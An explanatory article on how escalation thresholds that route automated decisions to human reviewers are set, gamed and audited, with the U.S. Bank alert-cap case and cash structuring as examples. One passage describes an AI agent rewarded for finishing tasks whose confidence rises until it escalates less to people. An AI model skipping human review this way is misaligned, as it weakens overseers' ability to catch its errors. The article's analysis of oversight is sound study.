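# How the rules that send AI decisions to human reviewers are gamed, drift and are kept honest

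## What an escalation threshold is and how it can stop working

Many organisations let software decide most of their cases and send the rest to people. A bank's monitoring system clears most payments and sends a few to an investigator. A social media company's classifier leaves most posts alone and sends some to a moderator. An AI agent that edits files or answers customers works mostly on its own but occasionally stops to ask a person. In most such systems, a model or a set of rules gives each case a *score*, such as an estimated risk or the model's confidence in its own answer. If the score crosses a fixed line, called the *escalation threshold*, the case goes to a human; otherwise the software decides it alone.

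The *subject* is the person, account, post or transaction being judged. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the system and sets the threshold, and the *reviewer* is the human who decides an escalated case. Operators usually watch the *escalation rate*, which is the share of all cases that go to reviewers, and the *yield*, which is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer finds a real problem. They would most like to know the number of *missed cases*, which needed review and never reached a reviewer, but that number is harder to get.

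The effect of raising a threshold is easy to confuse because it depends on whether the score measures risk or confidence. Cases with high risk scores go to review, so raising a risk threshold means fewer reviews, while cases with low confidence scores go to review, so raising a confidence threshold means more.

Someone nearly always gains when a case is not sent to a human reviewer. A fraudster avoids investigation, the operator saves on reviewers' hourly pay, and an AI agent's developers may have rewarded it for finishing jobs without help. The threshold works only while a given score means what it meant when the operator set the threshold, and all of these parties can change what the score means.

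### Where the line should go

Start with the case where nobody is gaming anything. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best threshold from two prices. An AI agent makes a prediction and has some probability *p* of being correct. It can act on the prediction or hand the case to a person. Handing it over always costs the price of a review. Acting costs nothing if the prediction is right and the price of an error if it is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − *p*) times the price of an error. Escalation is the cheaper choice when the review costs less than that, which rearranges to:

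escalate when *p* < 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, the threshold is 1 − 5/100, or 0.95. When the AI's confidence is 0.97, the expected cost of an error is $3, so a $5 review isn't worth it. At 0.90 the expected cost is $10, so the case is worth reviewing.

No other threshold does as well as 0.95. Raising the threshold slightly affects only the cases right at it, adding a review for each one and avoiding its expected error. This helps until the threshold reaches 0.95, after which the error avoided is too small to justify the extra review.

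Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, describe the classic form of the rule, Chow's rule of 1970. It sets the penalty for an error at 1 and the penalty for declining to answer at *c*, and the system declines whenever the most likely answer has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. If *c* is 0.05, a system facing a yes-or-no question answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.95, answers "no" when it is below 0.05, and passes everything else to a person. They also point out that the exact probability doesn't matter, only which side of the line it falls on, so cases at 0.96 and 0.99 get the same treatment. A score can therefore be quite wrong in the middle of its range and do no harm, while a small error right at the line changes what happens to a case.

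Researchers study models of this kind under the name *selective classification*: the model may decline to decide a case it is unsure of. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out the usual measures. Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. A designer can cap the risk and go for as much coverage as possible, or fix the coverage and accept the lowest risk available. (An operator with twelve reviewers and no budget for a thirteenth has fixed the coverage, whether or not anyone put it that way.)

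*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a way to set a threshold that caps a model's error rate on the cases it answers. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the method could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the right label would be missing from the model's five best guesses at most 2% of the time, but the model answered only about 60% of the images. A guarantee like this covers new cases drawn from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold, but not cases that somebody has altered in order to pass.

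Everything so far assumes that *p* is a true frequency. This requires *calibration*, which means that the model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that such probabilities can be hard to estimate with deep neural networks. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who also measured how eight language models escalate in practice, work out the cost of a constant bias. Suppose the agent overrates itself by 0.03. It compares *p* + 0.03 with 0.95, so it escalates only when *p* is below 0.92, although the settings page still shows 0.95. Cases with a true probability between 0.92 and 0.95 now go through unchecked, and those at the bottom of that range carry $8 of expected error where a review would have cost $5. Underconfidence of the same size moves the effective threshold to 0.98, so the operator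 pays $5 to review cases with as little as $2 of expected error. A larger bias in either direction raises the total cost.

The formula also assumes that a review has a fixed cost and always gives the correct answer. Suppose instead that reviewers get 4% of their cases wrong. A review then costs $5 plus $4 of expected error, and the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.91. If reviewers are good at some kinds of cases and bad at others, no single threshold for the model's confidence is right for all of them.

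*Learning to defer* means training a model to choose between deciding a case and passing it to a human, based on how well each would decide it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a skin-cancer detector that does badly on melanomas without pigment. A plain confidence rule would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its low confidence. Learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty for passing a case with the reviewer's loss on that case, and the two approaches are equivalent when that loss is the same for every case. The experiments used partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers, so they support the method but provide little evidence about how real reviewers err.

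A threshold may also make reviewers less reliable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, scored 125 actions by coding agents for risk from 0 to 100 and simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. Escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, so these percentages should not be applied to real reviewers. But with any reviewer who tires quickly enough, escalating everything will let more dangerous actions through than escalating some smaller share, so escalating too much is not always a safer error than escalating too little.

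### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits that wording to Strathern (1997) and illustrates it with colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

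A risk score begins as a regularity of this sort, because high scores went with harmful cases in past data. The operator then puts pressure on that regularity by attaching consequences to a score of 70.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy, meaning the thing measured in place of the real goal, can diverge from that goal. The mildest is the regressional variant, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects on its noise. If an operator tries twenty candidate escalation rules for a month and keeps the one with the best yield, some of that rule's lead was luck, and its yield will probably be lower the next month. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

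In the extremal variant, selection pushes into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, an understaffed operator might keep raising the threshold until only scores of 99 and above reach a reviewer. The model was trained on ordinary cases, so the queue may then contain mostly broken records, such as a customer born in 1900, and very little crime. *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply, often with little warning.

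In the causal variant, the controller's own intervention causes the failure. For example, a manager notices that months with few escalations tend to have little fraud, and so sets a target for fewer escalations. Staff raise the threshold and escalations fall, but fraud continues as before, because the low number of escalations had been a result of low fraud, not a cause of it.

The last variant is adversarial, in which someone with different goals breaks the relationship. For example, a seller of counterfeit handbags works out that the brand name pushes a listing over the escalation threshold, and misspells it. Manheim and Garrabrant connect one form of this to Campbell's law, which holds that the more heavily decisions rely on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it.

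El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Roughly, over-optimising wastes effort if the measure is off by a modest amount everywhere, but if the measure is usually close and occasionally off by a huge amount, hard optimisation tends to find the cases where it is far off.

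### Four sources of failure

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, argues that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use and that the regressional effect hardly seems to be what the original law was about. The breadth matters for escalation rules because a money launderer, a bank keeping its alert numbers down without its regulator's knowledge and an AI agent trying to increase its reward could all count as adversarial, yet the remedies have little in common. It is more useful to ask who, if anyone, did the optimising.

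Often the subjects of the decisions adapt while the threshold and the model stay the same. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) models people who change how they look to a classifier whenever the reward for an automatic "yes" outweighs the effort of the disguise. Those close enough to the threshold therefore change just enough to clear it. Subjects don't need to have read the rule to do this, because they can make a few attempts and remember which ones went through.

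The operator can defeat its own escalation rule by adjusting it. Reviewers are expensive and most alerts are false, so the operator can always make a respectable argument for raising a risk threshold a little. This failure should be the easiest to catch, because someone has to change the threshold itself.

When an AI agent decides for itself whether to ask a human, it supplies both the confidence estimate and the decision that depends on it. If its developers reward finished tasks and penalise interruptions, training can raise its confidence without anyone editing a setting or the agent intending it. By the algebra above, a uniform rise of 0.03 has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.92.

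A threshold can also stop working because of *drift*, a change over time in the cases or in what the score means, which need not be intended. If a new payment app becomes popular or teenagers change their slang, a score that used to mean a one-in-six chance of harm can come to mean one in thirty. Reviewers can change too, which is the subject of *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026).

These causes can interact. If drift lowers the yield, an operator may respond by raising the threshold, and subjects will then work out where the new threshold is.

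### Ten thousand cases

Suppose a system scores 10,000 cases from 0 to 100 for risk, and 200 of them are harmful. With the threshold at 70, the system escalates 500 cases, of which 160 are harmful. For simplicity, this example assumes that reviewers are always right. As before, a review costs $5 and a harmful case that gets through costs $100.

The subjects behind 80 of those 160 cases could learn what drives the score and get their scores below the threshold. Alternatively, the subjects could do nothing and the operator could raise the threshold to 85.

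| | Escalated | Harmful cases found | Yield | Missed | Cost of reviews and misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 70 | 500 | 160 | 32% | 40 | $6,500 |
| 80 harmful cases get under 70 | 420 | 80 | 19% | 120 | $14,100 |
| Operator raises threshold to 85 | 200 | 110 | 55% | 90 | $10,000 |

Misses more than double in both cases, but the yield falls with evasion and rises when the operator raises the threshold, so it doesn't show whether the rule still works. It can also mislead. An operator who sees the yield fall from 32% to 19% might reasonably conclude that the rule has become wasteful and raise the threshold, when evasion calls for lowering it. An operator who moves the threshold to 85 can report a yield of 55% despite the extra misses.

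Yield is an average over the whole queue, but the choice of threshold should depend on the cases at the queue's edge. Of the 300 cases that scored between 70 and 85, 50 were harmful, or one in six. The cost rule for a risk score is the reverse of the confidence rule, so at these prices a review pays for itself whenever the chance of harm is above 5%. The operator stopped reviewing these cases even though their rate of harm was more than three times that level. This saved $1,500 in reviews and added $5,000 in harm. Pressing for yield here looks like what El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the strong form of Goodhart's law.

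(Note also that a score of 70 never meant a 70% chance of harm. Many risk scores only rank cases, and somebody has to find out what probability a given score stands for, and then find out again when it changes.)

### Selective labels

A real operator knows how many cases were escalated and what the reviewers found, and it calculates the yield from these. It doesn't know how many cases were missed.

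If the 80 offenders in the second row had given up crime instead of keeping their scores below the threshold, their cases would have been harmless and scored low. The system would still have escalated 420 cases, and reviewers would still have found 80 harmful ones, a yield of 19%. But there would have been 40 missed cases instead of 120. Because the reviewed cases would look the same whether offenders were deterred or evaded review, no analysis of those cases can tell the two apart.

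The operator also can't work out what share of the harm it catches. At the original threshold, it knows of 160 harmful cases and has never reviewed the other 9,500 cases. If none of those is harmful, the system catches everything. If all of them are, it catches less than 2%. The operator can rule out both extremes by common sense, but not from the reviewed cases.

This is the *selective labels* problem, in which true outcomes are known only for the cases someone chose to review. Lakkaraju and colleagues coined the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. An older version of the problem in medicine is called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. If doctors run the definitive test only on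 patients who already look ill, estimates of how well they diagnose can be biased. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields where researchers have found the problem, including hiring, policing, credit, financial auditing and content moderation.

Mistakes are easier to discover in some fields than in others. Turan singles out bank fraud as a field where the truth can eventually come out. Cardholders usually complain when they spot a strange charge, but money laundering has no equivalent victim to report it.

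It is also lopsided, as *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) shows with an example from a consulting job. A small-loans company wanted to know whether software could do better than its loan officers. When the software would have refused a loan that the officers had made, the company could check which was right, because it knew whether the borrower had repaid. But when the officers had refused a loan that the software would have made, there was no repayment record to check.

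An escalation threshold is lopsided in the same way. An operator with a threshold of 70 can see from its records exactly what a threshold of 85 would have done, including the 50 harmful cases it would have missed. But it can't tell what a threshold of 60 would have caught, because cases scoring between 60 and 70 weren't reviewed. The records can therefore always supply figures for a plan to review less, but never for a plan to review more. Once the operator moves to 85, cases between 70 and 85 also go unreviewed, so next year's analyst won't find harmful cases like those 50.

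Models trained on such records have the same gap. The closest parallel to escalation is a child-maltreatment hotline, where the agency learns how a case turned out only if a worker screens the call in. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated this by hiding the outcomes of screened-out cases from the training data. Every method that learned from outcomes performed worse. Only a model that predicted the workers' decisions, which are recorded for every call, performed as well as before.

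A system that keeps learning while in use can widen the gap further. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language-model system that learns when to involve a person from feedback that arrives late and covers only the cases the system handed over. If such a system wrongly becomes confident about some type of case, it stops handing over that type and so stops receiving corrections. Restoring them requires labels from cases that the rule would not have escalated. *Below-threshold testing* provides these labels by having reviewers examine a sample of cases that scored just too low for escalation.

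## U.S. Bank: alert limits set by the number of staff

American banks must monitor their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. At a large bank, software does most of this monitoring. It raises an *alert* when transactions match a rule or are unusual for the customer. An investigator then examines the account and decides whether to file a *suspicious activity report*, which law enforcement agencies can use to start or extend an investigation.

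Under the rules summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) against U.S. Bank, a bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no lawful purpose the bank can discover. The bank doesn't need proof of a crime. The yield of its alerts is therefore the share that left an investigator suspicious enough to file a report, and some of those customers will have done nothing wrong.

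From at least 2009 until 2014, U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the country, chose how many alerts to investigate based on how many investigators it employed. The main account is FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018).

### How the bank held alerts down

From 2004, the bank ran its transactions through a commercial system called SearchSpace. One of the system's tools, Security Blanket, scored activity each month by how unusual it was for the customer and added up the scores for each account. The other was a set of 22 rules, which the bank called Queries, for detecting particular signs of suspicious activity.

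The vendor of Security Blanket recommended setting a fixed number of alerts instead of a fixed threshold. The bank followed this advice and sent the highest-scoring accounts to review each month until it reached that number. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the number fell from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while the bank was growing.

When an operator reviews a fixed number of alerts, the score that triggers a review changes with the number of cases. In the earlier example of ten thousand cases, 500 scored above 70 and 200 scored above 85. If that operator had twice as many cases, with the same mix of scores, and still reviewed only 500, its threshold would rise from 70 to just under 85. Nobody would have edited a setting, so the change wouldn't appear in a log of configuration changes, which makes an operator's own tampering harder to detect.

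The bank also capped the six Queries that generated the most alerts. It seems to have picked them for their volume, not because their alerts were poor. According to the Justice Department, the capped Queries had historically led to more reports than Security Blanket had.

A third limit prevented the Queries from producing another alert on an account for 90 days after the first, however suspicious the new activity looked and whether or not the first alert had led to a report. A limited review of three Queries in 2013 concluded that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. (The Justice Department's figure is "as many as 6,000".) Some of these probably concerned accounts that the bank had already reported, so the number of customers who escaped notice would be smaller.

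Even an alert that got through all this might go unreviewed. When the bank looked at its wire transfers in June 2013, it found alerts on more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some double counting, and it had reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

FinCEN attributes the limits to staffing. The bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period. In 2012, when its assets were over $340 billion, it had 30 (32 by the Justice Department's count). It paid them below the market rate, and competitors hired them away. An employee wrote in notes that the number of Query alerts worked depended more and more on staffing alone, and called this "a risk item". In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that the staff were "stretched dangerously thin", projected a 47% rise in alerts and said an increase in the number of alerts worked was unavoidable. The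 bank kept the limits in place for years afterwards.

### The test worked, and the bank stopped the test

From 2007, the bank ran below-threshold testing on the Queries, sampling the alerts just under the limits to see whether the limits should change.

In November 2011 the staff added up the past year's results and found that, on average, 50% of the transactions reviewed in the tests had led to a suspicious activity report. The Justice Department gives the averages as a range, from 30% to 80%.

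Those are very high figures for cases that the system was set to ignore. When half the cases just below a limit warrant a report, the cost rule for risk scores supports that limit only if missing a report costs at most twice as much as an investigator's review. Very probably no one at the bank believed that, and the bank also had a legal duty to report.

The 50% is the right figure for deciding whether to lower the limits a little, but it doesn't hold for all the suppressed alerts, because yield is presumably lower further down the ranking.

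Some employees concluded that the bank should lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 it stopped the testing instead. FinCEN found that it did so because the tests kept exposing a problem the bank was failing to address, and the Justice Department calls the bank's internal explanation a pretext. In 2009 the anti-money-laundering officer had written that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the testing should lead the bank to work more alerts. An operator that has already decided not to hire more staff has little use for such tests, and good reason to fear them, because they leave a record that it knew what it was missing.

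Nobody at the bank sampled the alerts below the Query limits in this way again until 2014, when it hired an outside consultant. Of 68 accounts that had fallen below the Query limits in 2013, the consultant found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26, or 38%. The same was true of 21 of 97 accounts below the Security Blanket limit. These samples are small, and an unexplained account is not the same as a filed report, but the results are consistent with the bank's own tests. The consultant also estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more reports between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept the Security Blanket limit at 1,000 a month instead of cutting it to 500.

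The bank later reviewed old transactions without the alert limits, which produced about 24,000 new alerts and 2,121 late reports on transactions worth more than $700 million. FinCEN traces 1,528 of the reports, covering over $318 million, to alert suppression. The rest came from other failures, such as leaving non-customers' money transfers out of the monitoring system.

Overall, the look-backs yielded roughly one report for every eleven alerts, far below the 50% in the tests. This is about what one would expect, because removing a limit entirely brings in much weaker cases than sampling just below it. The low yield also means that catching every reportable case would have taken a great deal of work. But each look-back covered only six months, and the limits lasted at least five years, so the 1,528 late reports are a minimum.

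### Who could have noticed

Banks are supposed to have someone independent check that their monitoring works. In 2008 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found that U.S. Bank had not validated SearchSpace. By 2010 the system had been validated, but by a person whose main job was running it, so the OCC asked for an independent validation.

The manager of SearchSpace then began writing a validation document twice a year and having a colleague sign it. The manager assured the colleague that signing did not mean validating anything. The colleague read the document, judged that it made sense and signed. The manager thought a regulator would probably force the bank to hire outside auditors one day, at a cost of at least tens of thousands of dollars, and told the colleague that until then "you are sufficient".

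The bank also kept the limits from its regulator. Compliance staff, largely on the chief compliance officer's instructions, told the OCC about weaknesses only when it asked about them specifically. When new officials took over the anti-money-laundering programme in 2012, their predecessors told them that regulators knew about the monitoring practices and had at least tacitly approved them. If an examiner had known about the below-threshold testing and asked for the results in 2011, the bank might well have provided them, and the case might have ended three years earlier.

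In 2013 employees prepared slides for the chief executive that described the alert caps as manipulation of the system's output and warned of missed reports and fines. FinCEN said in 2018 that the chief compliance officer, whom it did not name, removed the references to alert caps and added favourable material. FinCEN's 2020 account differs somewhat. In that version, according to Bethencourt's *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures*, the slides clearly stated that the bank had capped its alerts, but Michael LaFontaine, the executive who met the chief executive that November, talked about other problems.

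The head of the anti-money-laundering programme exposed the caps in May 2014 by bypassing LaFontaine and emailing the bank's chief risk officer. The OCC raised questions in June, and the chief risk officer brought in an outside lawyer to investigate. LaFontaine resigned the same month the OCC raised its questions.

### The penalties, and the case for LaFontaine

In February 2018 FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million, the OCC added $75 million, and the bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. Under such an agreement, prosecutors hold off on a criminal trial while the company keeps to certain terms. The parent admitted that the bank had wilfully failed to maintain an adequate programme. Some payments counted towards more than one of these sums, and Bethencourt puts the total at more than $613 million.

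Two years later FinCEN fined LaFontaine $450,000. According to a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer* (2020), this was the first time it had penalized a bank compliance officer. He had been chief compliance officer, then deputy risk officer, and from 2012 chief operational risk officer. FinCEN said that two subordinates had told him the caps made the monitoring system inadequate, and that the OCC had warned the bank several times against limiting its monitoring to fit the size of its staff.

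In his favour, FinCEN acknowledged that he had pressed for and obtained money to replace the whole monitoring system, although it judged this insufficient. He had also personally recruited the two officials who warned him again after mid-2012. Bethencourt points out that FinCEN did not say who decided to stop the below-threshold testing. ACFCS, an association of financial-crime specialists, reports that some people thought penalising him might be unlawful because, in their view, only anti-money-laundering officers and the board are responsible for gaps in a programme.

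He could not claim that the problem was new, because the OCC (2010) and FinCEN had already penalised Wachovia, another large bank, in a case that also involved capped alerts. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010), to which Wachovia consented without admitting or denying the findings, describes how the bank monitored payments for foreign banks that held accounts with it. Wachovia handled more than six million of their wire transfers a month. Staff routinely adjusted the monitoring system so that it produced about 300 alerts on these banks each month, and the system dedicated to wires at times produced as few as 80. A single alert could combine as many as 30,000 transactions. After Wachovia removed the caps in April 2009, the number of wire alerts began to fluctuate and sometimes passed 500.

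The steady monthly count of 300 alerts should have revealed the limit, because payments rise and fall from month to month and alerts that follow risk should too. An examiner could have seen the flat count on a chart of monthly alerts without reviewing any accounts. Yet according to Bethencourt, neither LaFontaine nor his subordinates thought the Wachovia case important enough to change anything at U.S. Bank.

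### Isn't some limit unavoidable?

A bank can fairly reply that it will never have enough investigators to look at everything, so it has to set a limit somewhere. Regulators accept at least part of this. The FFIEC, the council of federal agencies that examine banks, acknowledges in its examiners' manual, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. Ranking accounts by score and working down from the top is also a sensible way to use thirty people. If the scores are any good, this will find more suspicious activity than choosing the same number of accounts another way.

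That justifies a limit for a month, but not for five years, because a bank can hire in that time. U.S. Bank treated the number of investigators as fixed, although it was the bank's own decision. Below-threshold testing shows a bank whether such a decision was sound. If investigators find almost nothing just under the limit, the limit is doing little harm and the bank can prove it. At U.S. Bank, however, an additional investigator could have expected to file a report on about half the alerts, at least at first.

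A separate reason for telling the regulator is that the bank pays the investigators, while most of the harm from unreported laundering falls on people outside the bank. Without oversight, the bank will tend to hire too few investigators even if its calculations are honest. A regulator that can see both the limit and the test results can push back. The U.S. Department of Justice asked the court for roughly this remedy, under which U.S. Bank would meet with FinCEN annually for two years, explain why its resources were sufficient and identify the independent tests it had run.

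Disclosing the bank's limits would not have made them acceptable, because a limit is bad if the alerts below it have a 50% yield. Removing a limit without adding staff doesn't help either. Compliance Services Group, a consultancy, describes a Texas bank whose analysts averaged 100 alerts a day. If that means 100 each, an analyst had less than five minutes per alert in an eight-hour day. That bank's compliance officer also cut the number of alerts under review without enough justification, and the bank paid an $8 million penalty.

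The tests at U.S. Bank became evidence against it, which may discourage other banks from testing. But avoiding tests does not guarantee that a bank will avoid a penalty. FinCEN also penalised Wachovia, where it found little record of any analysis of whether the number of alerts was appropriate. Still, it seems unwise to let banks choose whether to test below their alert thresholds, since the results may embarrass them.

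### What the rules require now

Under the FFIEC manual, a bank's management should document its thresholds, explain why they suit the bank's risks and test them periodically. The compliance officer or senior management should generally approve changes, and someone independent should validate that the system detects what it is meant to detect. According to the accompanying examination procedures, the volume of alerts should not be "tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels", which leaves room for staffing to be one consideration among several.

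New York has a more detailed rule, Part 504, for state-chartered banks, branches of foreign banks licensed there, check cashers and money transmitters. It doesn't cover national banks such as U.S. Bank. The text on Justia requires institutions to test a monitoring programme before and after it goes live, document its thresholds, keep analysing whether those thresholds are still relevant, and provide enough funding to comply. It doesn't mention below-threshold testing by name, but a bank could hardly judge a threshold without looking at cases below it. Each April, the board or a senior officer must confirm that the programme complies.

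The draft of the New York Department of Financial Services' *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* (Part 504) would have forbidden what U.S. Bank did, which was to alter its programme because it lacked the resources to review the alerts. The final version, from 2016, dropped that ban. It requires an institution that finds a serious weakness to document the weakness and its plans for fixing it, and to keep those records open to inspection. The rule therefore makes shortfalls visible only if the institution looks for them.

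To reduce the burden on banks, the Federal Reserve and other agencies issued answers to common questions about suspicious activity reports in October 2025. The agencies said the answers changed no existing legal requirement. Regulators had long encouraged banks to record why they decided not to file a report, but that record is now explicitly optional, as Money Laundering News' *Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) explains. Validators may therefore have fewer written explanations to use when checking whether investigators were right to close their alerts.

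In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader reform, with a comment period that ran until 9 June. According to Mondaq's *Modernizing AML/CFT*, independent testing would remain a required part of a bank's programme. Federal banking regulators would have to consult FinCEN before taking certain supervisory or enforcement actions, which could make their demands more consistent but could also slow down an examiner who has found a problem. The proposal would also have banks direct more resources to higher-risk customers and activities, and fewer to lower-risk ones. A bank could cite that to justify reviewing fewer low-risk alerts, but it would be a poor defence of U.S. Bank's 90-day rule, which blocked new alerts on accounts because those accounts had recently looked suspicious.

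## Cash deposits kept under the reporting limit, and the theory of gaming a known threshold

The reporting limit on cash is public, unlike the alert limits at U.S. Bank, which were internal settings that customers could not look up. An American bank must file a *currency transaction report* with FinCEN when a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in one day. Some customers split a large sum into smaller ones to stay under the limit. Regulators call this *structuring*, and it is a federal offence in its own right.

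FinCEN (2025), answering banks' questions together with the federal banking regulators, defines structuring as carrying out cash transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, for the purpose of avoiding the report. Someone who pays $6,000 into one bank on Monday and $6,000 into another on Thursday is structuring if that was the reason for splitting the money. The definition doesn't depend on where the cash came from, so a restaurant owner who splits lawful takings to avoid the report commits the same offence as a drug dealer who does the same.

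### A report that few people read

The $10,000 limit is a reporting limit, not an escalation threshold, because crossing it doesn't send a case to a human reviewer. Bank staff check who the customer is and file a form, which FinCEN keeps in a database that investigators can search. Nobody has to judge whether the deposit looks suspicious. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that financial institutions filed about 167 million of these reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and that law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal. Some agencies also download the data into their own systems, and the portal doesn't count the reports they read there.

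Splitting cash deposits to stay under the reporting limit, known as structuring, is still the best-documented case of people adapting to a public threshold. The Treasury set the limit in 1972 and has never changed it, so people have had half a century to learn it. The rules against evading the limit show how people do it. In 1987 the Treasury told banks to add up a customer's cash transactions over the day, because people were making several small deposits instead of one large one. A customer can respond by spreading deposits over several days or banks, but the legal definition of structuring covers that too. Suspected structuring is also one of the grounds for a suspicious activity report.

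There is less good evidence on how often this happens. Anthony (2026), testifying to the House for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that a transaction below the $10,000 limit was among the most common reasons for suspicious activity reports, along with doubts about where a customer's money came from. These reports record banks' suspicions, and some of those customers will have deposited $9,000 only because that was the amount they had. The selective labels problem also applies here, because the reports leave out anyone who split a sum well enough that no bank noticed.

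Splitting a cash deposit to stay under the reporting limit makes a human review more likely. A customer who pays in $15,000 at once generates a form that probably nobody will open. Paying in $7,500 on Monday and $7,500 on Tuesday to avoid the form is an offence, and if the bank's software detects the pattern, an investigator may examine the account.

### Proposals to raise the limit, and an order that lowered it

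The reporting limit has drifted because its dollar amount has stayed the same since 1972, so inflation has brought many more everyday transactions under the rule. GAO calculates that the limit would have stood at about $72,880 in 2023 if the Treasury had adjusted it for inflation, and that the adjusted limit would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

Several people in Washington want to raise the reporting limit. The STREAMLINE Act, a Senate bill, would raise the cash limit to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to congress.wiki's summary. House Republicans wrote to FinCEN in June 2026 asking for higher limits on both cash and suspicious activity reports, and put the yearly cost of complying with the underlying law at $59 billion (Orrick, 2026). In July, FinCEN's director told lawmakers that senior Treasury officials might raise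 the limits, although the agency's pending proposal did not include this (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel that the administration was moving toward looser reporting requirements (Hill, 2026, *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*).

PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) adds that the Treasury may consider how long a bank has known a customer. That seems sensible for honest customers, though it might make old accounts more valuable to people with cash to hide.

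Supporters of a higher limit point out that nobody has shown $10,000 to be the right number. Anthony notes in a comment letter that $10,000 would have bought two Corvettes when the Treasury chose the limit. The IRS, by contrast, calls the present limit a key indicator of financial crime and reports a 98% conviction rate for its criminal cases that used bank filings in fiscal years 2023 to 2025. But those filings include suspicious activity reports as well as cash reports, and the conviction rate doesn't show how many cases would have failed without the filings.

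A better argument for the present limit is that it forces criminals to choose between two options that can each leave a trace. Someone with $25,000 of drug money must either let the bank file a report or split the deposit and risk a charge of structuring. With a limit of $30,000, the same person could deposit the whole sum at once without triggering a report. Structuring would become rarer partly because fewer people would need to do it.

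FinCEN has lowered the reporting limit along the Mexican border. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes an order that runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027. It requires businesses such as currency exchangers and cheque cashers in listed parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000 up to $10,000. PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware* notes that an earlier version started at $200. FinCEN also invites these businesses to report customers who seem to be splitting transactions to stay under $1,000, so it evidently expects people to game the new limit too.

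The order is meant to generate leads, but it also works a little like below-threshold testing. GAO could calculate the effect of a higher limit because it had records of everything above $10,000. Records of smaller transactions are much scarcer. The border reports supply some, but they come from businesses and places that FinCEN chose because it thought they were risky.

### The gap and the pile-up

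*Strategic classification* is the study of decision rules whose subjects can change how they look in order to get a better result. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, credit Hardt and colleagues (2016) with the first work under that name. In the usual set-up, the operator announces a rule and the subjects then respond to it. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, write out the response as a simple comparison. A subject with score *x* moves to the threshold *t* if doing so changes the decision and

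cost of moving from *x* to *t* < gain from the better decision

Otherwise the subject does nothing, since moving part of the way costs money and achieves nothing.

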